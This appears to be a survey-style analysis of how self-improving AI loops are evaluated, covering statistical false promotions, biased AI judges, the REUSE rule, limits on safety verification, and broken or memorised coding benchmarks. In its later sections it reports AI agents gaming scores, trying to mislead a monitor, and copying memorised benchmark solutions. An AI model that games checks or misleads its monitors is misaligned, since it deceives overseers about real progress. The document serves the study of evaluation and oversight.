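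Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that even with an anchor that contains no mistakes, which keeps the evaluator from drifting, the evaluator cannot learn distinctions that are missing from the anchor's cases. They suggest using the anchor as a guardrail and adding other objectives, such as the adversarial pool, to improve the evaluator further. Those objectives need their own justification, and the pool is justified only as long as most of its outputs really are bad.

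Developers can instead add labelled examples from each new generation to the anchor. This addresses the lack of coverage, since the new cases come from the work the evaluator has to judge. But it requires someone who can tell whether the latest outputs are correct, and it means that scores on the anchor can no longer be compared over time. An evaluator that scores 85% on the extended anchor may be better than one that scored 90% on the original. To find out, developers have to keep the old evaluators and run them on the new cases too.

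## Deciding which changes to keep when tests are reused

An evaluator can mislead a loop even when all its labels are correct and no candidate exploits it. A test contains a limited number of tasks, so every score is partly luck. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring changes therefore keeps some false promotions, which are changes that scored better without being better.

### What a loop reports when nothing improves

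Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate how much progress a loop would appear to make if none of its changes helped, in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. (A different Chen is the lead author of the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*.) In their calculation, the loop scores its starting system, then scores *N* proposals in sequence and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. They assume that every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system, so the scores differ only by chance, and that the errors are independent.

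The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting system. The second has a 1 in 3 chance of being the highest of three scores, the third a 1 in 4 chance of being the highest of four, and so on. The expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1)

which is 4.2 for 99 proposals and 6.5 for 1,000.

The loop ends with the system that scored highest of all 100. If the errors are normally distributed, that score is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value. The starting system's score is on average equal to the true value, so the measured gain also averages 2.51 standard errors. On a test of 100 tasks with a 50% pass rate, one standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The loop would keep about four changes and the measured pass rate would rise from 50% to about 62.5%, but the average gain on new tasks would be zero because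 none of the changes improved the system.

The false gain depends on the number of proposals scored, regardless of how the loop divides them into rounds. It grows slowly, reaching about 16 points after 1,000 proposals. A test with four times as many tasks would halve it.

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because all the candidates face the same tasks and similar systems tend to fail on the same ones. If a test contains many easy tasks, all the scores rise together and the comparison between candidates is unaffected. When every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the shared part cancels out and the false gain shrinks to 2.51 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors. With a correlation of 0.75, the 12.5 points become about 6. The loop still accepts 4.2 proposals on average, because the ranking depends on the part of the errors that is not shared. It accepts none only if the errors are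 perfectly correlated. Correlation may partly explain why studies of ImageNet and Kaggle, two heavily reused sources of machine-learning tests, found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

A search that learns from its results can produce larger false gains than independent tries. Suppose 25 unrelated, useless changes each gained 2 standard errors on a test by luck. A candidate that combines all 25 adds up their lucky gains, so its total gain is 25 times as large. Its random variation is only √25, or 5, times as large, so it appears to beat the starting system by 10 standard errors. No realistic number of independent tries would produce such a result. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this kind of construction in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* to prove limits on how long a loop can reuse a test.

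Chen and colleagues therefore treat the null loop as a reference point rather than a bound on what real loops do. Even so, a 10-point gain after 99 proposals on a 100-task test is no evidence of progress until the developers have ruled out luck. To do so, they can test the final system on tasks that played no part in any choice, including which checkpoint to report. They can also run the same loop with shuffled feedback, from which it cannot learn, and measure the apparent gain.

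### When the audit shares the evaluator's bias

New tasks remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of a biased judge if a similar judge grades the new tasks. Chen and colleagues describe this with a coefficient λ, the fraction of the first judge's bias that the audit shares. It is 0 if the audit's errors have nothing to do with the judge's bias, and 1 if the audit uses the same judge in the same way. The average gain that the audit reports is

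true gain + λ × (increase in the judge's bias)

For example, a loop may improve its answers by 2 points while also making them more persuasive, so that the judge overrates them by 10 points more than before. The judge's scores then rise by 12 points. An audit with λ = 0.5 would show a gain of 7 points, and only an audit with λ = 0 would show the true gain of 2. Adding more tasks to the audit reduces the random error in the estimate of 7 but doesn't bring it closer to 2.

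Choosing a judge from another developer does not ensure a low λ. In Zhou's self-play experiment, accepted wrong answers rose about 0.4 times as much with the Llama judge as with the original judge, and about 0.7 times as much with the Gemma judge. These ratios are rough estimates of λ for each judge. Developers can estimate λ only with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as a program that checks the property being judged, a panel of experts whose agreement is known, or a fixed set of labelled cases. These references are hardest to get for open-ended work, where developers also rely most on AI judges.

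### Whether the improvement procedure itself got better

The distinctive claim of recursive self-improvement is that the loop becomes better at improving systems, and a better final system does not show this. Under the criterion Sunehag (2026) proposes in *From Grind to Grasp*, a successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue along a sequence of systems.

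Rising scores don't show whether the improver (the procedure that proposes changes to the system) has got better, because the system changes too. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B, because B is easier to improve. If a loop applied its old improver to A and its new one to B, the new improver would look eight times as good, although the two improvers are equivalent. A better improver may also look worse than it is, because it may gain little from a system that is already close to the maximum score.

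More runs do not help if each system is always paired with the same improver, because the data would fit equally well if the improver made no difference. Researchers have to apply an improver to a system it would not normally be used on. The most direct way is a swap test, in which the earlier and later improvers each start from the same system with the same budget, and an audit compares the resulting systems. The MetaRSI project ran a swap test on two copies of one released system. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

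Many studies instead compare a full run with one in which the improver stays frozen. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper, for example, compares its full method with a version in which the original agent makes all the modifications. The result shows that letting the improver change helped over the run as a whole. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so some of the full run's advantage may come from working on systems that are easier to improve.

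A swap test also requires an improver that researchers can separate from the system it improves. When one language model serves as both, they can have the old and new models each improve the same third system, but this does not directly measure how well each model improves itself. To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that each new improver had a larger advantage than the last.

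### How often studies make these checks

Chen and colleagues counted how many studies report evidence of these kinds. They searched for papers up to 17 October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract, and found 114 that ran and evaluated an improvement loop. The main results cover the 90 that describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

| Check | Studies that report it |
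|---|---|
| Any evaluation beyond the tasks that guided development | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Comparison with another method at an equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Audit of two or more full reruns of the loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Control run with removed or randomised feedback | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| Old and new improver compared from the same start at an equal budget | 4 of the 26 that claim a better improver (15%) |

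The 90% figure comes from a lenient count, which includes 14 studies that also used the evaluation tasks to make choices, such as which checkpoint to report, and 8 that did not explain how they separated the tasks.

The shortage of reruns matters because a loop's results can vary widely from run to run. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, 30 runs of one method from the same starting system improved accuracy by between 4.8 and 10.8 percentage points, so a study that reported only one run could have published either figure.

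Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 made a related comparison, and 22 of those comparisons favoured the new procedure. Only four of the 23 were swap tests with equal budgets; three favoured the later improver and one gave a mixed result. This is some evidence that improvers can get better, but far less than the 22 favourable comparisons suggest. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system also changed its own evaluator, and 8 of these reported no fixed reference, such as an anchor, to control the changes.

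An AI assistant proposed the census's codes in the first pass, and people checked only a random sample and the comparisons of improvers. A third reader settled the disagreements in the sample and sided with the human coder in 174 of 177 cases. Under the corrected codes, 45% of the 22 self-described studies in the sample evaluated on unused tasks and 14% had audited reruns. The census's figure of 60% for evaluation on unused tasks is therefore probably too high, but the conclusion that audited reruns are rare holds. The census also counts a control as absent if researchers ran it but did not report it. A set of 20 better-known works, including STaR and the Darwin Gödel Machine, showed a similar pattern, with audited reruns in a quarter of them.

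### REUSE

The simplest protection against false promotions is to use a new test for every decision, but few developers have enough tasks to do that. Sun and colleagues designed a rule called REUSE for loops that must use one test throughout.

Standard statistical corrections can allow for choosing the best of several candidates and for testing over many rounds by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. But they assume that nobody used the test data to choose the candidates, and a loop violates this assumption as soon as test results influence what it tries next. REUSE deals with this by limiting the information the loop receives from the test. Each round proceeds as follows.

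1. The proposer, which may be a language model, writes up to *K* candidates. It can use separate development data as freely as it likes, but all it knows about the test is which earlier candidates the system kept.
2. REUSE runs each candidate and the current system on the same test tasks. It counts the tasks that only the candidate passes and those that only the current system passes.
3. It calculates how often a fair coin would favour the candidate at least as strongly. If the two disagree on 40 tasks and the candidate wins 30 of them, the probability is about 0.1%.
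4. A candidate passes if this probability is below the limit for the round. If several pass, the one with the largest gain replaces the current system.
5. The proposer learns which candidate was kept, if any. It does not see the scores.

Restricting the feedback makes it possible to count every comparison that could occur. Once the development data and the proposer's random choices are fixed, the record of decisions determines which candidates come next. Suppose a loop with eight candidates per round has made three promotions by round 100. There are 156,849 ways to place them among the 99 earlier rounds and 8³ ways to choose the candidates, which gives about 80 million possible records. Each record leads to eight comparisons. The test data can affect which record occurs but not which comparisons follow from it, so an ordinary statistical test is valid for each comparison.

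REUSE divides the total permitted error α among all the possible comparisons. In round *t*, after *p* promotions, each comparison receives

δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) · (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) · C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*^(*p* + 1)]

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to place *p* promotions among the earlier rounds. By default, half of δ sets the limit in step 4, and the other half goes towards a running lower bound on the total improvement. All the shares together add up to no more than α. If α is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the whole run is a real improvement.

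"Real" here means that the new system would score higher on further tasks from the same source. REUSE does not protect against faults in the scoring. A candidate with an exploit that works on all tasks of this kind will also score higher on new ones, so REUSE will keep it.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a task in which a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adjusted a program that predicts forest types from map data. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round. They used a separate set of 50,000 examples, which no method could use, to check whether each promotion was a real improvement. The table gives totals over 30 runs with a 2,000-example test.

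| Rule for keeping changes | Promotions | False promotions | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, building on one of the four best systems so far | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.7 points |
| Highest score, building on the current system | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.0 points |
| Ordinary significance test for each candidate | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.5 points |
| Significance test with the permitted error split equally | 38 | 0 | 2.4 points |
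| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.0 points |

REUSE made no false promotions, but with only 97 promotions the true rate could be as high as about 3%. An ordinary significance test eliminated most false promotions without any special theory. With 10,000 test examples, the equally split test also made no false promotions and gained 6.9 points, nearly as much as REUSE's 7.2, so REUSE's advantage was greatest when test data were scarce.

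The false promotions did little harm in this experiment. The simple rule of building on the current system and keeping the highest score reached the same true gain as REUSE. Its worst false promotion lost 0.9 points, and it overstated its final gain by 0.4 points. If the program was right about 80% of the time, the null loop with independent errors would predict an overstatement of about 3 points after 1,600 candidates. Correlated errors and the many candidates too poor to compete probably explain much of the difference. REUSE helped on this task by showing which changes were real improvements, but it did not produce a better program.

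### What the guarantee costs in missed improvements

REUSE has to demand stronger evidence as the run continues, so it misses more small improvements. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest improvement it can reliably detect is roughly

√(2*d* ln(2/δ) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of test tasks and *d* the share of tasks on which the two systems disagree. With 2,000 tasks, a disagreement rate of 10% and eight candidates per round, this is about 2.7 percentage points in the first round. In round 100, after three promotions, it is about 6 points. A single ordinary significance test would need a gain of only about 1.2 points to reach its 5% threshold.

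The limits are even tighter for agents that are expensive to evaluate. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested each agent on at most 200 tasks. With that many tasks, the threshold in the first round would be about 8 points, and few single changes to an agent improve its score by that much.

Developers can keep the threshold lower by using the test less often. In the main experiment, the proposer refined a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it only when the development results looked good enough. In a follow-up experiment with the same settings, it submitted a draft about four times per run. If the system tests one candidate at a time, the threshold for the fourth test, after three promotions, is about 3 points instead of 6. Small gains could accumulate in the draft until together they were large enough to detect. The smallest improvement that REUSE promoted was 1.2 points.

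REUSE's strong final results depend a good deal on plentiful development data, which a loop working on expensive or novel tasks may lack. A variant that tested a candidate in every round made only 30 promotions in 30 runs, all of them real improvements, while the rule of keeping the highest score made 390, of which 315 were real.

For a broad class of rules that promote a candidate when its score passes a threshold, Sun and colleagues prove that the threshold must rise at a comparable rate. If it rises much more slowly, an adaptive proposer can almost certainly cause a false promotion, even when it sees only the decisions. The proof uses a proposer built to defeat the test, so an ordinary search may do less damage, but reinforcement learning may find such a strategy without anyone designing it.

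### Whether total risk can stay finite

The single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a loop that continues indefinitely, with a gate that decides which changes are safe to accept. At step *n*, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ, the true-positive rate. Scrivens requires both that the sum of all the δₙ be finite, so that there is some chance of never accepting an unsafe change, and that the sum of all the TPRₙ be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting safe ones.

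To keep total risk finite, δₙ has to shrink towards zero. If safe and unsafe changes look partly alike to the gate, a stricter standard also rejects more safe changes. Scrivens makes this precise with the inequality

TPRₙ ≤ *C* · δₙ^β

where *C* and β depend on how much the two kinds overlap, and β can be chosen anywhere within a range below 1. If δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p* for some *p* above 1, and the overlap meets a technical condition, the true-positive rates also have a finite sum. The gate then accepts only a limited number of safe changes, however long the loop runs.

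Scrivens acknowledges an exception to this result. If δₙ shrinks very slowly, for example as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), the total risk is still finite but the proof fails, and the best possible classifier may meet both conditions. The number of safe changes it accepts would then grow without limit, but extremely slowly.

The comparison is easier to interpret for a finite run. Suppose the gate gives each change a score, the scores of unsafe changes are normally distributed, and those of safe changes have the same distribution shifted up by one standard deviation. A total risk budget of 1 over a million changes allows a false-acceptance rate of one in a million. The cut-off must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change, which is 3.75 above the average safe one. Only about 87 in a million safe changes score that high. A sound verifier never accepts an unsafe change, so it uses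 none of the risk budget. If it can prove half of the safe changes safe, it accepts 500,000 in a million.

The difference is much smaller over short runs, at about 9 against 50 for 100 changes. Both figures are counts of safe changes and do not measure how much each change improved the system. The 500,000 also depends on an assumption about how often proofs succeed.

The figure of 87 depends heavily on the assumed separation of one standard deviation. The next table applies the same formula to larger separations. If each test separates safe changes from unsafe ones by one standard deviation, and the tests' errors are independent, averaging *k* tests of a change increases the separation to √*k* standard deviations.

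| Separation (standard deviations) | Independent tests needed | Safe changes accepted in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 4 | about 3,000 |
| 3 | 9 | about 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 | about 230,000 |
| 5 | 25 | about 600,000 |

With 25 independent tests per change, the classifier would accept more changes than the hypothetical verifier. The limit therefore depends partly on how much evidence a developer collects for each decision, since the theorem assumes that the overlap between safe and unsafe changes does not keep shrinking. Independence is again hard to achieve, and the separation may be far below one. Scrivens reports separations between 0.06 and 0.09 for three physical control systems, and at those values the classifier would need thousands of independent tests to match the verifier.

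The theorem also assumes continuous changes, such as small adjustments to a model's weights. It may not apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems, which edit source code or prompts.

### What separates a sound verifier from a classifier

Scrivens's main example of a sound verifier starts from a system known to be safe by a margin *m*. If moving the weights by a distance *x* can change the system's behaviour by at most *L* · *x*, then every change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. The verifier accepts these changes and rejects all others.

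This verifier is also a yes-or-no rule computed from the weights. If it accepts some safe changes and no unsafe ones, safe and unsafe changes do not fully overlap, which contradicts an assumption of the impossibility theorem. The theorem and the example can both be correct only if the classifier uses less information than the verifier, such as a few summary features instead of the distance from the safe system. The important distinction is whether anyone can identify a region that contains no unsafe changes, not whether the gate is called a classifier or a verifier.

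Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, allowing changes to about 147,000 of the language model's 124 million parameters. A change counted as safe if it did not double a standard measure of prediction error. All 50 random changes inside the radius were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it, so the verifier rejected many harmless changes. The claim of zero false acceptances depends on *L*, which Scrivens estimated from random samples with an added safety factor. The fully proven version covered at most 17,408 parameters. The experiment also used random changes, whereas a self-improving system would select its changes for a high score.

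A change that stays close to the starting system may be safe but not useful. To move further, the loop has to establish a new safe starting point and measure its margin again, which brings back the original evaluation problem.

### Where sound checks are available

Sunehag distinguishes two properties of a test. A test is sound if everything that passes meets the goal, and complete if everything that meets the goal passes. Ordinary unit tests are complete when their expected outputs are right, because every correct program passes them, but they are not sound, because a program that just looks up the expected answers also passes. Raising the pass mark cannot exclude that program, since it already scores 100%. Soundness matters most when a test decides which changes to keep, because an unsound test can accept changes that fail to meet the goal, while an incomplete one only misses improvements.

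Sound checks exist where someone can state the whole requirement formally. A proof checker can confirm that an optimised program gives the same outputs as the original on every input. Algebra can confirm that a new routine for multiplying matrices, like those AlphaEvolve found, is exactly correct. If a function has only a few million possible inputs, a computer can try them all. In these cases, developers can use a search of any strength to propose changes, as long as the checker has no faults that the search can reach.

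These checks mostly establish that a change has preserved something. Showing that the new routine is faster still requires measurement, which is noisy. No one has formally defined what it means for a language model to be better at research or to give more helpful explanations, so no checker can prove that an update to its weights improves it in either way.

A loop can use both kinds of gate on the same change. If a change is meant to speed up a routine in a training system, for example, a proof can show that the outputs are unchanged, and a statistical rule like REUSE can test whether the measured speed-up is real. For most changes to a model's weights, only the statistical gate is available. Its guarantee holds only if the test tasks represent the work that matters and the search has received no information about them beyond the permitted feedback.

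## The supply of hard tasks, ground truth and expert review

Statistical gates use up test tasks, and audits use up trusted labels. People have to produce most of both. A loop that tries more changes or works on harder problems needs more tasks, labels and reviewer time, and the supply may not keep up.

### How quickly hard tests run out

A test can rank two systems only on tasks that one passes and the other fails. When a system passes nearly everything, the test stops showing whether the next generation is better.

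FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, reached that point quickly. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of Tier 4, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut the tier from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections cannot explain most of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a strong enough model could have scored 58% by solving the rest.

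METR has a similar shortage of very long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, and METR regards time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. One more success on those five tasks raises the pass rate for them by 20 percentage points, which is one reason METR's highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are so uncertain.

Longer tasks also take longer to calibrate. Suppose a developer wants 50 tasks of 16 hours each and asks three people to attempt every one to measure how long it takes. That requires 2,400 hours of skilled work, or just over a year for one person. With 160-hour tasks, it would take one person more than a decade. A developer could use fewer attempts or estimate the lengths, but the resulting scale would be less certain.

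### Why errors in a test matter more as scores rise

Suppose 5% of the tasks in a test reject every correct solution and the rest are sound. A model that can solve 20% of the problems will fail 81% of the test, and only about one in 80 of those failures will be a correct solution that was wrongly rejected. A model that can solve 98% will fail about 7% of the same test, and 71% of those failures will be correct solutions.

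Tasks that accept wrong solutions most distort a hard test's early scores, when models can solve few of its problems, while tasks that reject correct solutions most distort the later scores. If 5% of tasks accept any solution, 71% of passes are false for a model that can solve only 2% of the problems, but hardly any are false for a model that can solve 98%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test nearing the end of its usefulness. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500, which took about ten expert reviews per task kept. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the test.

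OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required a detail the problem never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. If no honest solution could pass those 82 tasks, the highest honest score on all 500 tasks would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The true ceiling could be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. An audit that starts from failures is also unlikely to find lax tests, because models pass them.

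A system can still exceed the highest score achievable honestly if it knows what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce at least some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory.

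Near the ceiling of such a test, a real improvement in programming hardly raises the score, but better memory of the published repairs still does. A self-improving loop that kept using the test would therefore favour memorisation, even though nobody had designed an exploit.

### What 80.3% means on SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation later the same year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the set). Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken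 overall.

It is tempting to subtract the broken tasks and conclude that the true score is about 50%, or to say that 80.3% out of a possible 70% means the models have mastered everything. Neither follows, because "broken" covers tests that are too strict, tests that are too lax, and misleading or incomplete instructions. With 30% of tasks broken, the overall score is 0.3 times the pass rate on broken tasks plus 0.7 times the pass rate on sound ones. Several combinations give 80.3%:

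| Pass rate on broken tasks | Pass rate on sound tasks |
|---|---|
| 34% | 100% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 72% |

The pass rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 100%. That range is too wide for comparing two leading models or deciding whether a change to one of them helped. The 57-point rise over the eight months is more informative. Broken tasks can account for at most 30 of those points, so the pass rate on sound tasks must have risen by at least 39 points.

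The table also implies that models passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because failing all of them would cap the score at 70%. Lax tests explain only part of this. The engineers named low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Adding these to the 65.9% they judged sound gives 75.3%, still five points short of the reported score, so models must have passed some tasks whose tests or instructions were faulty in other ways. They may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, which is a real skill, or they may have known the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

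### Reviewing twice as many changes

Tests cover only part of what matters in a program, and companies have traditionally had colleagues read each change before accepting it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

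If each developer spends the same number of hours on review as before, the time per change falls to 1/2.09, or 48%, of what it was. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the time per line falls to roughly 27%. The company's totals give nearly the same drop in time per change, since the number of changes rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold.

The company did not simply read everything twice as fast. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. In absolute terms, for every 100 changes in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026:

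| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| With a reviewer's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved or reviewed without comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, and the typical reviewer wrote about three a month throughout. Careful human review therefore grew roughly in line with the number of people available to do it. Automation and approvals without comments handled the rest of the increase in work.

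Coarse measures of quality changed little. The share of changes that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If the automated reviewers had let through many changes that broke the product, someone would probably have undone them.

The flat merge and revert rates are weak evidence of anything more. The merge rate reflects what the review process accepts, and that process had become more lenient or more automatic. A revert requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a change and undo the change instead of patching it, and fewer people were now reading the code. A constant revert rate also means more reverts in total when there are more changes. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, against 1.8 times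 for all changes. These fixes may have repaired old faults that developers finally had time for, or new ones that AI had introduced, but the data do not show which. Neither rate would reveal code that works today but is hard to maintain.

This is one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, but developers elsewhere report similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey in which developers said AI-assisted writing had increased their review burden because of both the number and the quality of changes. They also said AI review helped with speed and quality, but those who had adopted it did not report less difficulty keeping up. This may be because AI review doesn't save much time, or because the most overloaded teams were the most likely to adopt it.

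### Expert judgement of research

Running code provides at least some check on it, but for an open research question, the only available evaluator may be one of the few people who have worked on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper, which the original authors then graded.

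The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers, and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial data sets, abandoned them too early, and presented the weak negative results as findings. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers, which could have made them harsher. But both verdicts were clear, and other readers can check the faults the reviewers listed.

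The experiment also tested AI systems as reviewers. The agents could send their drafts to a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The separate copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

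Kirgis and colleagues caution that this is limited evidence about the AI reviewers, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The experiment gives some information about the true-negative rate but none about the true-positive rate. To measure the true-positive rate, researchers would need to include good papers, written by either AI or humans.

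This kind of evaluation is scarce. Grading took the experts days, so the study covers only two papers, and a question becomes less useful as a test once its answer is public. Ordinary peer review is easier to obtain but much noisier. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's paper reviewers are anchored to human acceptance decisions, so other human reviewers might have labelled some of the cases differently.

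### AI systems as a source of evaluation

The best reason for optimism is that AI can do much of the checking too. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, while engineers found 249. OpenAI says that such flaws are easier to detect than they were even a short time ago. But the agents were weakest at identifying the fault that matters most for selection, low-coverage tests, which accept incomplete work. They named these as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, less than half the engineers' figure.

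In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further and automated most of a research programme at Anthropic. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults out of small language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

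The checks on their results were unusually thorough:

- The score combined three to five benchmarks by a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero.
- A further benchmark stayed hidden from the agents, on files that the operating system prevented them from reading.
- A method was disqualified if it clearly reduced the model's general ability.
- Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any result, and an AI monitor compared the description with the code.
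- The best methods then went through Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and through a test on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The leading method scored higher than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Most of the gains also appeared in the Petri audits, which were not used to choose the methods. The agents' best methods scored higher than the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which there were human ideas. This comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, both of which Chen and colleagues point out.

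A second AI check of all 1,601 attempts confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots, and 2.4% is best read as a lower bound.

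These results are good evidence that AI can run a long series of checks that people would not have time for, but weaker evidence that it can supply the standard for those checks. People had already built and validated benchmarks for all ten faults, and when the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. The number of good, independent benchmarks limited the amount of trustworthy automated research.

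One experiment came closer to a self-improving loop. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the Petri score also guided the search, so it was no longer an independent check.

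Chen and colleagues expect the checks to get slower. Their method works because a trial takes half an hour, but some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and measuring them may take many such runs. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

### Growth models with limited review

How much would a shortage of evaluation slow self-improvement? Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a simple way to think about it. Small gains in research ability amplify from one generation to the next when

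*R* = χ*a*/σ

is greater than 1. Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI ability would raise later research productivity if nothing were lost on the way, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. The factor χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the potential gain that survives evaluation and integration and reaches the next system. If *a* is 3 and σ is 2, a loop that loses nothing has *R* = 1.5 and amplifies its gains. If half of the gain is lost, *R* is 0.75 and the gains fade.

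Burtsev notes that human review and other bottlenecks can limit progress as the volume of work rises, which would lower χ, the share of real gain that gets through to the next system. Lenient review can raise the number of accepted changes without raising χ, because a change accepted by mistake adds nothing to that system.

Slow evaluation slows growth even when no improvements are lost. When research is very fast, the growth rate of a small gain approaches (ln *R*)/τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. With *R* = 1.5 and τ of six months, a small gain doubles in about 10 months. If thorough review stretches τ to a year, doubling takes about 20 months, however many ideas the system produces.

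Burtsev's scenarios are more optimistic about χ than this discussion suggests. Burtsev assumes that χ starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as AI becomes more capable, so that evaluation and integration improve along with everything else. In the scenario with *a* = 3, this rise in χ lifts *R* slightly above 1 for a while. If χ stayed at 0.5, *R* would start at 0.75 in that scenario and only fall, but it would still start at 1.5 or higher in the scenarios with *a* at 6 or more. All of these values are illustrative, since nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ for a real laboratory.

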